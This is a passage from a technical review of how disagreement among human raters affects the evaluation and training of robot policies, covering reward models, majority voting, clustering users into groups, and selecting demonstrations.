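The third test would be the most convincing for execution quality, because no sensor measures it. One group could train with a rubric that puts gentleness first, and the other with a rubric that puts speed first. If training mainly improves perception, both groups should notice the same bumps and reach similar verdicts. If agreement rises within each group but falls between them, the rubric is responsible. Both effects would probably occur to some degree.

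The aid built by Lyu and colleagues comes close to the second test, because it points out collisions without telling people how many points to deduct. If it also made people agree more, that would suggest that overlooked details cause many disagreements. But the aid also influences what people consider, because it highlights whichever feature is most unusual. One participant said he would fall back on features like power use when his main criteria couldn't separate two rollouts. Two people looking at the same chart may therefore agree because it drew their attention to the same feature.

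A lab may be happy for its raters to adopt the rubric's priorities, for example if a customer has specified how the robot should behave. But it shouldn't then describe the scores as what people in general prefer.

### Written reasons, experts and ordinary users

Asking raters to explain their choices is easier than training them for four hours. Jangir and colleagues, who collected the RobotArena ∞ comparisons, say that requiring written justification "led to more accurate human annotations". They give no figures, and it isn't obvious what "accurate" means when two rollouts are close and there's no correct answer. They had ten practice pairs with known answers, so they could have compared the error rates of workers who had to justify their choices with those of workers who didn't.

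The claim is plausible, since it's hard to describe a video without watching it. But writing could also change what people prefer. A dropped cup is easier to describe than a slight hesitation, so raters may give more weight to the drop. To test for both effects, researchers could ask a random half of the workers for reasons and repeat some pairs for everybody. The repeated pairs would show whether writing makes people more consistent, and comparing the two halves' choices would show whether it also changes their preferences.

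Jangir and colleagues used members of the public as raters and argue that this is a strength, because robots are meant to serve everyday users. That's a good argument for judging whether a scraped table matters, but a weaker one for judging whether the gripper touched the table, since an engineer may know better where to look.

The interviews by Lyu and colleagues suggest that ordinary users and specialists look at different things. Most interviewees knew little about robotics, and several said they wouldn't consider some specialist measures of robot arms because these were hard to interpret or unimportant. One ignored the arm and its tilt, and cared more about whether the object was safe and the task took an acceptable time. The later experiment included students, researchers and engineers, but not enough of each to compare them. Jangir and colleagues had no expert panel to compare with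 their workers.

Comparing experts with ordinary users directly would require both groups to judge the same rollouts. Suppose two experts agree with each other 85% of the time, and two ordinary users 75% of the time. If an expert and an ordinary user agree close to 80% of the time, halfway between the two figures, the groups mostly favor the same rollouts and the ordinary users are just less consistent in their choices. If an expert and an ordinary user agree only 65% of the time, the groups favor different rollouts.

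The next step would be to show the ordinary users what the experts had noticed, such as a gripper dragging a bin along the table. If the users then change their minds, the experts had seen something they missed, and the lab could have experts flag such events for other raters. If the users keep their original choice, more training would only teach them to answer like engineers.

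## What disagreement does to preference data and demonstrations

Labs use human judgments to train robots as well as to test them. They can use comparisons of rollouts to teach a robot which behavior people prefer, and quality ratings of demonstrations to choose which recordings it imitates. Disagreement affects these two uses differently, and most of the agreement figures so far come from rollouts.

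### How a choice changes a robot's behavior

Suppose a robot puts a cup on a tray twice, once quickly with a bump and once slowly without one, and a rater prefers the slow rollout. The usual way to train on that choice has six steps:

1. A reward model, normally a neural network, gives a number to each moment of both rollouts. The sum is the rollout's score.
2. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that the rater picks the slow rollout.
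3. A program calculates a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. A prediction of 50% costs 0.69 and one of 90% costs 0.11.
4. The program adjusts the network slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over hundreds or thousands of choices.
5. The robot tries out many movements, often in simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
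6. Raters compare some of the new rollouts, because the robot now does things that weren't in the earlier comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues trained policies this way in 2017. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes two follow-ups. PEBBLE needs fewer human labels, partly because it rescores old experience whenever the reward model changes. B-Pref replaces people with simulated raters that make controlled mistakes.

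Some labs skip the trial and error in step 5 and train on a fixed set of recordings that the reward model has scored. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes newer methods that skip the reward model too and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. These methods still learn from the same labels, so the same disagreements affect them.

An ordinary reward model gives a rollout one score, regardless of who is watching. If two people disagree about the rollout, training still produces a single score, and the robot will act on it.

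### When the disagreement is error

Suppose every pair of rollouts has a right answer, and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Three raters are unanimous if they are all right or all wrong:

P(unanimous) = (1 − e)³ + e³ = 1 − 3e(1 − e)

In R2S-Eval, the three annotators were unanimous on at least 68% of the same-outcome pairs from LIBERO. Taking that minimum at face value gives an e of about 0.12, so roughly one label in eight would be wrong. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two of the three raters are:

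3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.04

So the vote cuts the error from 12% to 4%, and with five raters it would be 1.5%.

Majority voting cuts the share of wrong labels from 12% to 4%, a big improvement, but it may not change the robot's behavior much. If the slow rollout is better, the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.88/0.12) = 2.0 with individual labels and by ln(0.96/0.04) = 3.2 with majority votes. Independent errors shrink the differences between scores, but with enough labels they don't reverse the ranking.

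Extra votes on the same pair also leave fewer labels for new pairs. Suppose a lab can collect 300 labels to compare two policies, and policy A performs better in 60% of pairs. With one label on each of 300 pairs, A should win about 58% of them, which is 2.7 standard errors from an even split. With three labels on each of 100 pairs, A should win the majority vote in 59% of them, but this is only 1.9 standard errors from an even split because there are fewer pairs.

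All of this assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. If votes split because people are guessing on close pairs, more votes won't help on those pairs, because the majority of three random guesses is still random. More votes also won't correct a mistake that everyone makes because of a bad camera angle.

### When people want different things

Suppose 60% of raters want a fast robot, 40% want a gentle one, and all of them are sure. The fast rollout wins 60% of the pooled choices, so the reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. The result would be the same if every rater had a weak preference for speed and picked the fast rollout 60% of the time.

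Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to get the highest score. If the robot can be either fast or gentle, it will be fast every time, not 60% of the time. The size of the gap between the two scores matters only if another reward, such as one for finishing the task, competes with it.

More votes make this worse. Here is what happens if a lab draws raters at random from this population and keeps only the majority label:

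| Raters per pair | Fast rollout wins the vote | Gap in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 11 | 75% | 1.1 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.8 |

With 101 raters per pair, the training data appear to show near-unanimous support for speed, even though two in five people would have voted for the other robot. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, the way researchers combine legitimate disagreements determines which views the system can still learn from.

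*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends working out whether disagreement is noise, which researchers should fix, or a real difference in people's views, which they should record. Repeated judgments can help if the file records who gave each one. If 60% of people always choose speed and 40% never do, two choices by the same person always match, but if everyone chooses speed 60% of the time, they match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Once the lab deletes the rater numbers, it can't tell these two populations apart.

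### Experiments with mixed groups of raters

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of collecting the same number of labels from more people. The labels were crowdsourced comparisons of simulated walking and running robots. As the group grew from 10 people to 100, policies trained with a standard reward model got clearly worse, while policies trained with the researchers' own model, which blends the outputs of four scoring networks, hardly changed. With 100 people, policies averaged 77.4 with the standard model and 84.3 with the researchers' model, on a scale where 100 is about the level of an expert policy.

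This is good evidence that a mixed group of raters can harm training, but weaker evidence that the blend learned what different groups of people want. PrefMoE chooses its blend based on the rollout, not the rater, so a video gets the same score for someone who loves speed as for someone who hates it. The blend may just cope better with errors. When the researchers flipped more labels at random, the standard model lost about 6.8 points for every additional 10% flipped, and PrefMoE lost 3.4.

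The benefit also mostly disappears on object-handling tasks. On five simulated tasks, such as pressing a button and closing a drawer, PrefMoE succeeded 74.6% of the time on average and the standard model 73.4%, with a spread of about three points between training runs. Only ten people labeled those tasks, so they may not have disagreed enough for the blend to help.

Yuan and colleagues also tried filtering out labels that clash with the predictions of several small reward models. This method held up best against random flips, losing only 2.5 points for every 10% of labels flipped. But on the object-handling tasks it averaged 62.5%, compared with 62.7% for a basic reward model with no filter. The researchers think the filter threw away honest judgments about close pairs. That seems likely, because a minority opinion and a mistaken label can both clash with the models' predictions.

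Calling preference labels noisy can hide this problem. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's choices contradicted the simulator's reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons on two datasets of a robot hand manipulating a pen. The paper calls these labels exceptionally noisy, but random choices would contradict the reward only 50% of the time. Unless the 60% is due to chance in a small sample, people were consistently judging by something the reward doesn't measure, which is what asking them is meant to reveal. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) similarly suggests that weak results with crowdsourced labels may arise because the labels mix several different preferences.

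### One robot for everyone, or several

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) proposes training a few policies for different groups of users. Its method, PREC, starts with a handful of reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's labels. It then retrains each model mainly on its own users' labels, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In the example above, two groups would be enough to give everyone the robot they want.

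To test this, the researchers simulated 30 users, each of whom labeled 50 or 100 short clips of a moving robot as good or bad. The users put different weights on three qualities, including stability and energy use. Dividing the users into three or five groups, each with its own policy, produced higher average satisfaction than one policy for everybody, and higher satisfaction among the worst-off 30% of users. It also worked better than a separate policy for each user, since 50 labels are too few to train a good reward model. The pattern mostly held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

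Three policies are also more practical for a company than thirty, because it has to check each one before release. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered leg exoskeletons, for which US medical-device rules require software validation and a risk analysis.

The main weakness is that the users were computer programs with fixed preferences that combined exactly the three qualities in the simulation. Real people change their minds, as some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees did partway through a session. The lab also has to choose the number of groups in advance, and PREC will produce that many whether or not they exist. If the raters differ only by random error, splitting them up gives each reward model less data with no benefit. A lab should first check that people's choices are stable enough for groups to exist.

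### Asking about one quality at a time

People who want a fast robot and people who want a gentle one can still agree about which rollout was faster and which was gentler, even if they disagree about which quality matters more. Asking about speed and gentleness separately could therefore remove a lot of disagreement from the labels.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested separate questions on a real robot arm, though they were interested in clearer training data, not agreement between raters. Annotators compared pairs of videos on several qualities, such as speed, hygiene and damage, and in one task they came up with the qualities themselves. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies on a single overall preference per pair. They collected about as many labels for both methods, except for folding shorts, where matching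 the number would have taken too long.

| Task | One overall preference | Separate preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 77% | 94% |
| Put toast on a plate | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the chosen bowl | 19% | 81% |
| Average success | 34% | 75% |

The toast task suggests a reason for these large differences. One rollout may use the spatula but drop the toast, while another grabs the toast with the gripper, which is unhygienic. An annotator who has to say which is better overall will struggle, and may decide differently the next time.

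The average slightly overstates the advantage because it includes the cube task, which was designed to test whether users can direct the robot to a particular bowl, something a single overall preference could not capture well. Without that task, the averages are 73% and 39%, still a big gap for 20 rollouts per task and method. But on a simulated task of putting two objects in boxes, the success rates were 84% and 79%, with standard errors of 9 and 6 points, so separate questions made no clear difference there.

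The trained policy also takes a target score for each quality, so in principle an owner could ask for more speed or more care without retraining the robot. Torne and colleagues showed that this works for choosing a bowl or a peg. Whether one policy can satisfy both people who prefer speed and people who prefer gentleness is still untested.

In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) had five people compare videos of simulated robot hands catching objects, opening bottles and doing other tasks. The labelers judged only one quality, choosing whichever video looked more humanlike, or "Not Sure". They made 1,000 comparisons in each of four rounds, and the researchers added the reward learned from these comparisons to the ordinary reward for completing the task.

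By the end, the labelers preferred the retrained policies in 35.7% of comparisons and the original ones in 13.4%, and were unsure about the other 50.9%. But the average success rate on the 17 training tasks fell from 55% to 47%, which anyone looking only at the preferences would have missed.

The same five people supplied the training labels and judged the resulting policies. The policies evidently moved toward what these five consider humanlike, but other people may disagree. Ding and colleagues broke down the scores by labeler for two tasks and found that most labelers' scores matched the overall preference. Each labeler saw a different random sample of videos, so the exceptions could be due to the videos as much as the labelers.

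### Comparisons that nobody disputes

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) avoid most disagreements by constructing comparisons with obvious answers. They assembled over a million recordings of robots and people doing tasks, then paired them without asking anyone for new preferences. They rank a successful attempt above a failed one, a video of the requested task above a video of a different task, and a normal video above the same video with a section played backward, which makes the robot seem to undo its own work.

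This works well for teaching robots to complete tasks. Liang and colleagues checked how well the scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.31 for a model trained only to predict progress, 0.54 when they added comparisons, and 0.64 when they also added recordings of failures. On a real robot, reinforcement learning with Robometer's scores raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using another reward model's scores.

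It gives much less information about how well a robot did something, because two successes with the same progress score never form a pair of that kind. Robometer also uses only eight frames from each training video, partly so that it can't use a video's length as a sign of quality. That's sensible for judging completion, but it hides much of the difference between a quick rollout and a slow one, and a brief bump can fall between two frames. This would help explain why Robometer was nearly useless for ranking successes in the tests by Xue and colleagues.

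Human disagreement can still affect the training data. Some of the recordings came from RoboArena with an evaluator's progress score, and Robometer learns that the rollout with the higher score is better. If that evaluator gave no credit for touching the spoon but another would have, the data contain only the first evaluator's opinion.

### Choosing which demonstrations to imitate

When a robot learns from demonstrations, people's judgments of quality determine which recordings are in the training set. The robot then copies those recordings rather than trying to maximize a score. One sloppy recording among a hundred should therefore do limited damage, but if the judges consistently prefer a certain style, that style will show up in everything the robot does.

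A demonstration can also look bad and still be useful. If the robot drops a cup and the person controlling it has it pick the cup up again, many raters would mark the recording down, but it may be one of the few that show the robot what to do after a drop. So even when raters agree on which demonstrations look best, those may not be the best ones to train on.

Genua and colleagues tested selection directly, although with a program instead of raters. They scored 180 remote-controlled demonstrations of each of two tasks with Q, their measure of geometric precision. For each task, they trained one policy on the 100 highest-scoring demonstrations and another on 100 chosen at random:

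| Task | Best 100 by Q | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack a cube | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Place a can in a tray | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If all 40 attempts were independent, totals this far apart (18 against 11) would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But the attempts aren't independent, because they come from just four trained policies. Retraining a policy with a different random seed can change its success rate, and the researchers used only one seed for each. They reasonably call the study exploratory.

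Part of the improvement might also have come from excluding demonstrations that failed the automatic position check. None of them would make the top 100, but a random 100 would contain about three for the cube and four for the can. A fairer comparison would draw the random 100 from the demonstrations that passed the check.

The results also don't show that raters would choose demonstrations as well as Q does. Q measures how closely a demonstration follows scripted examples, so selecting by Q also makes the training set more uniform, which may help the robot whether or not people like how the demonstrations look. On the cube task, Q had a correlation of only 0.30 with the raters' scores for successful rollouts, yet selecting by Q seemed to help a lot. That correlation is very uncertain because it comes from 12 rollouts, but it's a reason not to assume that the demonstrations people like most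 train the best robot.

If a lab did want raters to choose demonstrations, adding more raters would help only moderately. Suppose a single rater's reliability on demonstrations is 0.58, the figure for successful rollouts, and that scores follow a bell curve. If one rater picked the best 100 of 180 demonstrations, about 80 of them would also be in the top 100 chosen by a very large panel. Averaging three raters' scores would raise that to about 87, while random selection would give about 56. The real figures could differ, because demonstrations by people controlling a robot may vary more or less in quality than policy rollouts do.

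Liang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the quality of the selection matters. They used Robometer to search a large collection of aimless robot activity for 100 clips that fit a given instruction, then trained policies on those clips. On two tasks, these policies succeeded 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative selection. The alternative selections also included many relevant clips, but the researchers attribute their poor results to failed and clumsy attempts among those clips. This is stronger evidence for discarding failures than for ranking successes.

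### What a lab should collect

Several raters can be useful on some of the close pairs, but a lab doesn't need three opinions on whether a success beats a failure. For pairs with the same outcome, the right number of raters depends on how much operator time a rollout takes. In simulation, a new pair takes almost none, so one label on each of many pairs is better, by the earlier calculation. On a real robot, more labels on fewer pairs can be better. Suppose each rollout takes two minutes of an operator's time and each comparison takes 15 seconds (Ding's labelers needed 10 to 20). The time needed for 300 pairs with one label each would then cover 268 pairs with three. At the error rates above, the three-label design would put policy A 3.1 standard errors ahead instead of 2.7.

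Reusing rollouts in new pairings is an easier alternative, since 20 rollouts of one task make 190 pairs, but 20 rollouts give only limited information about a policy.

It's worth having three people label a random sample of the same-outcome pairs, because otherwise the lab is guessing its error rate. If all three agree on 68% of 200 such pairs, the estimated error per label would be between 9% and 15%. The 400 additional labels take less than two hours. Giving some of the pairs to the same people twice would help separate carelessness from differences in taste.

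Annotators need one option for "equal" and another for "can't tell". "Equal" means that two rollouts deserve similar scores. Yuan and colleagues count a tie as half a preference in each direction, while Torne and colleagues let annotators declare ties but then drop them. "Can't tell" means that the video didn't show enough, so it should lead to a better camera view instead of a training label.

People use these buttons a lot, which leaves fewer preferences to train on. If half the training comparisons ended in "Not Sure", as in Ding's evaluations, 1,000 comparisons would yield only 500 preferences. A lab could offer grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that such grades make reward models less confident about close pairs, but using grades would bring back the leniency problem.

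If annotators labelled completion, quality and safety separately, the completion labels would reveal the kind of drop in success that Ding and colleagues found. The toast example shows how much an overall preference can obscure. Separate labels take longer to collect, however. Torne and colleagues found that each label was about 1.85 times faster to collect when annotators answered several questions about the same two videos. But with about five labels per pair in the toast task, each pair still took around 2.7 times as long as it would with one question. A lab with little money could ask every annotator about completion and safety, and about the finer qualities only when both rollouts succeeded.

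Even when raters label each quality separately, somebody still has to decide how much each one should count. Safety probably shouldn't be part of the total score, because a robot could then make up for a near miss by being fast. A fixed safety limit avoids that, but if the lab sets it to satisfy the most cautious rater, the robot may become too cautious to be useful.

Saving every individual vote with a rater number takes almost no extra work and lets the lab decide later how to handle disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that lowers the reward where people's annotations vary, which is impossible if the lab saved only the majority label. The method suits rollouts where nobody is sure what is right, but it is less suited to a population divided between people who prefer speed and people who prefer gentleness, because it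 would just lower the reward for both.

Rater ID numbers raise some privacy concerns, since a person's choices about a home robot may reveal something about their health or household. They're also of limited use if each person labels only five pairs. A lab would learn far more about stable differences between raters from 50 people labeling 40 pairs each than from 400 people labeling five each, though the smaller group is less likely to include unusual views.

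Liang and colleagues list contact force and grasp stability among the things their video-based model can't access, and adding more human raters wouldn't reveal them either. A force sensor can measure contact force directly, so raters don't have to guess it and can spend their time judging whether it was acceptable. That judgment is still needed, because a force that is fine for a can of beans may crush a paper cup. The sensor also costs money, needs calibration and can't be added to old recordings. For a robot that handles fragile objects or works near people, though, buying one is likely to be more useful than spending the money on more ratings.
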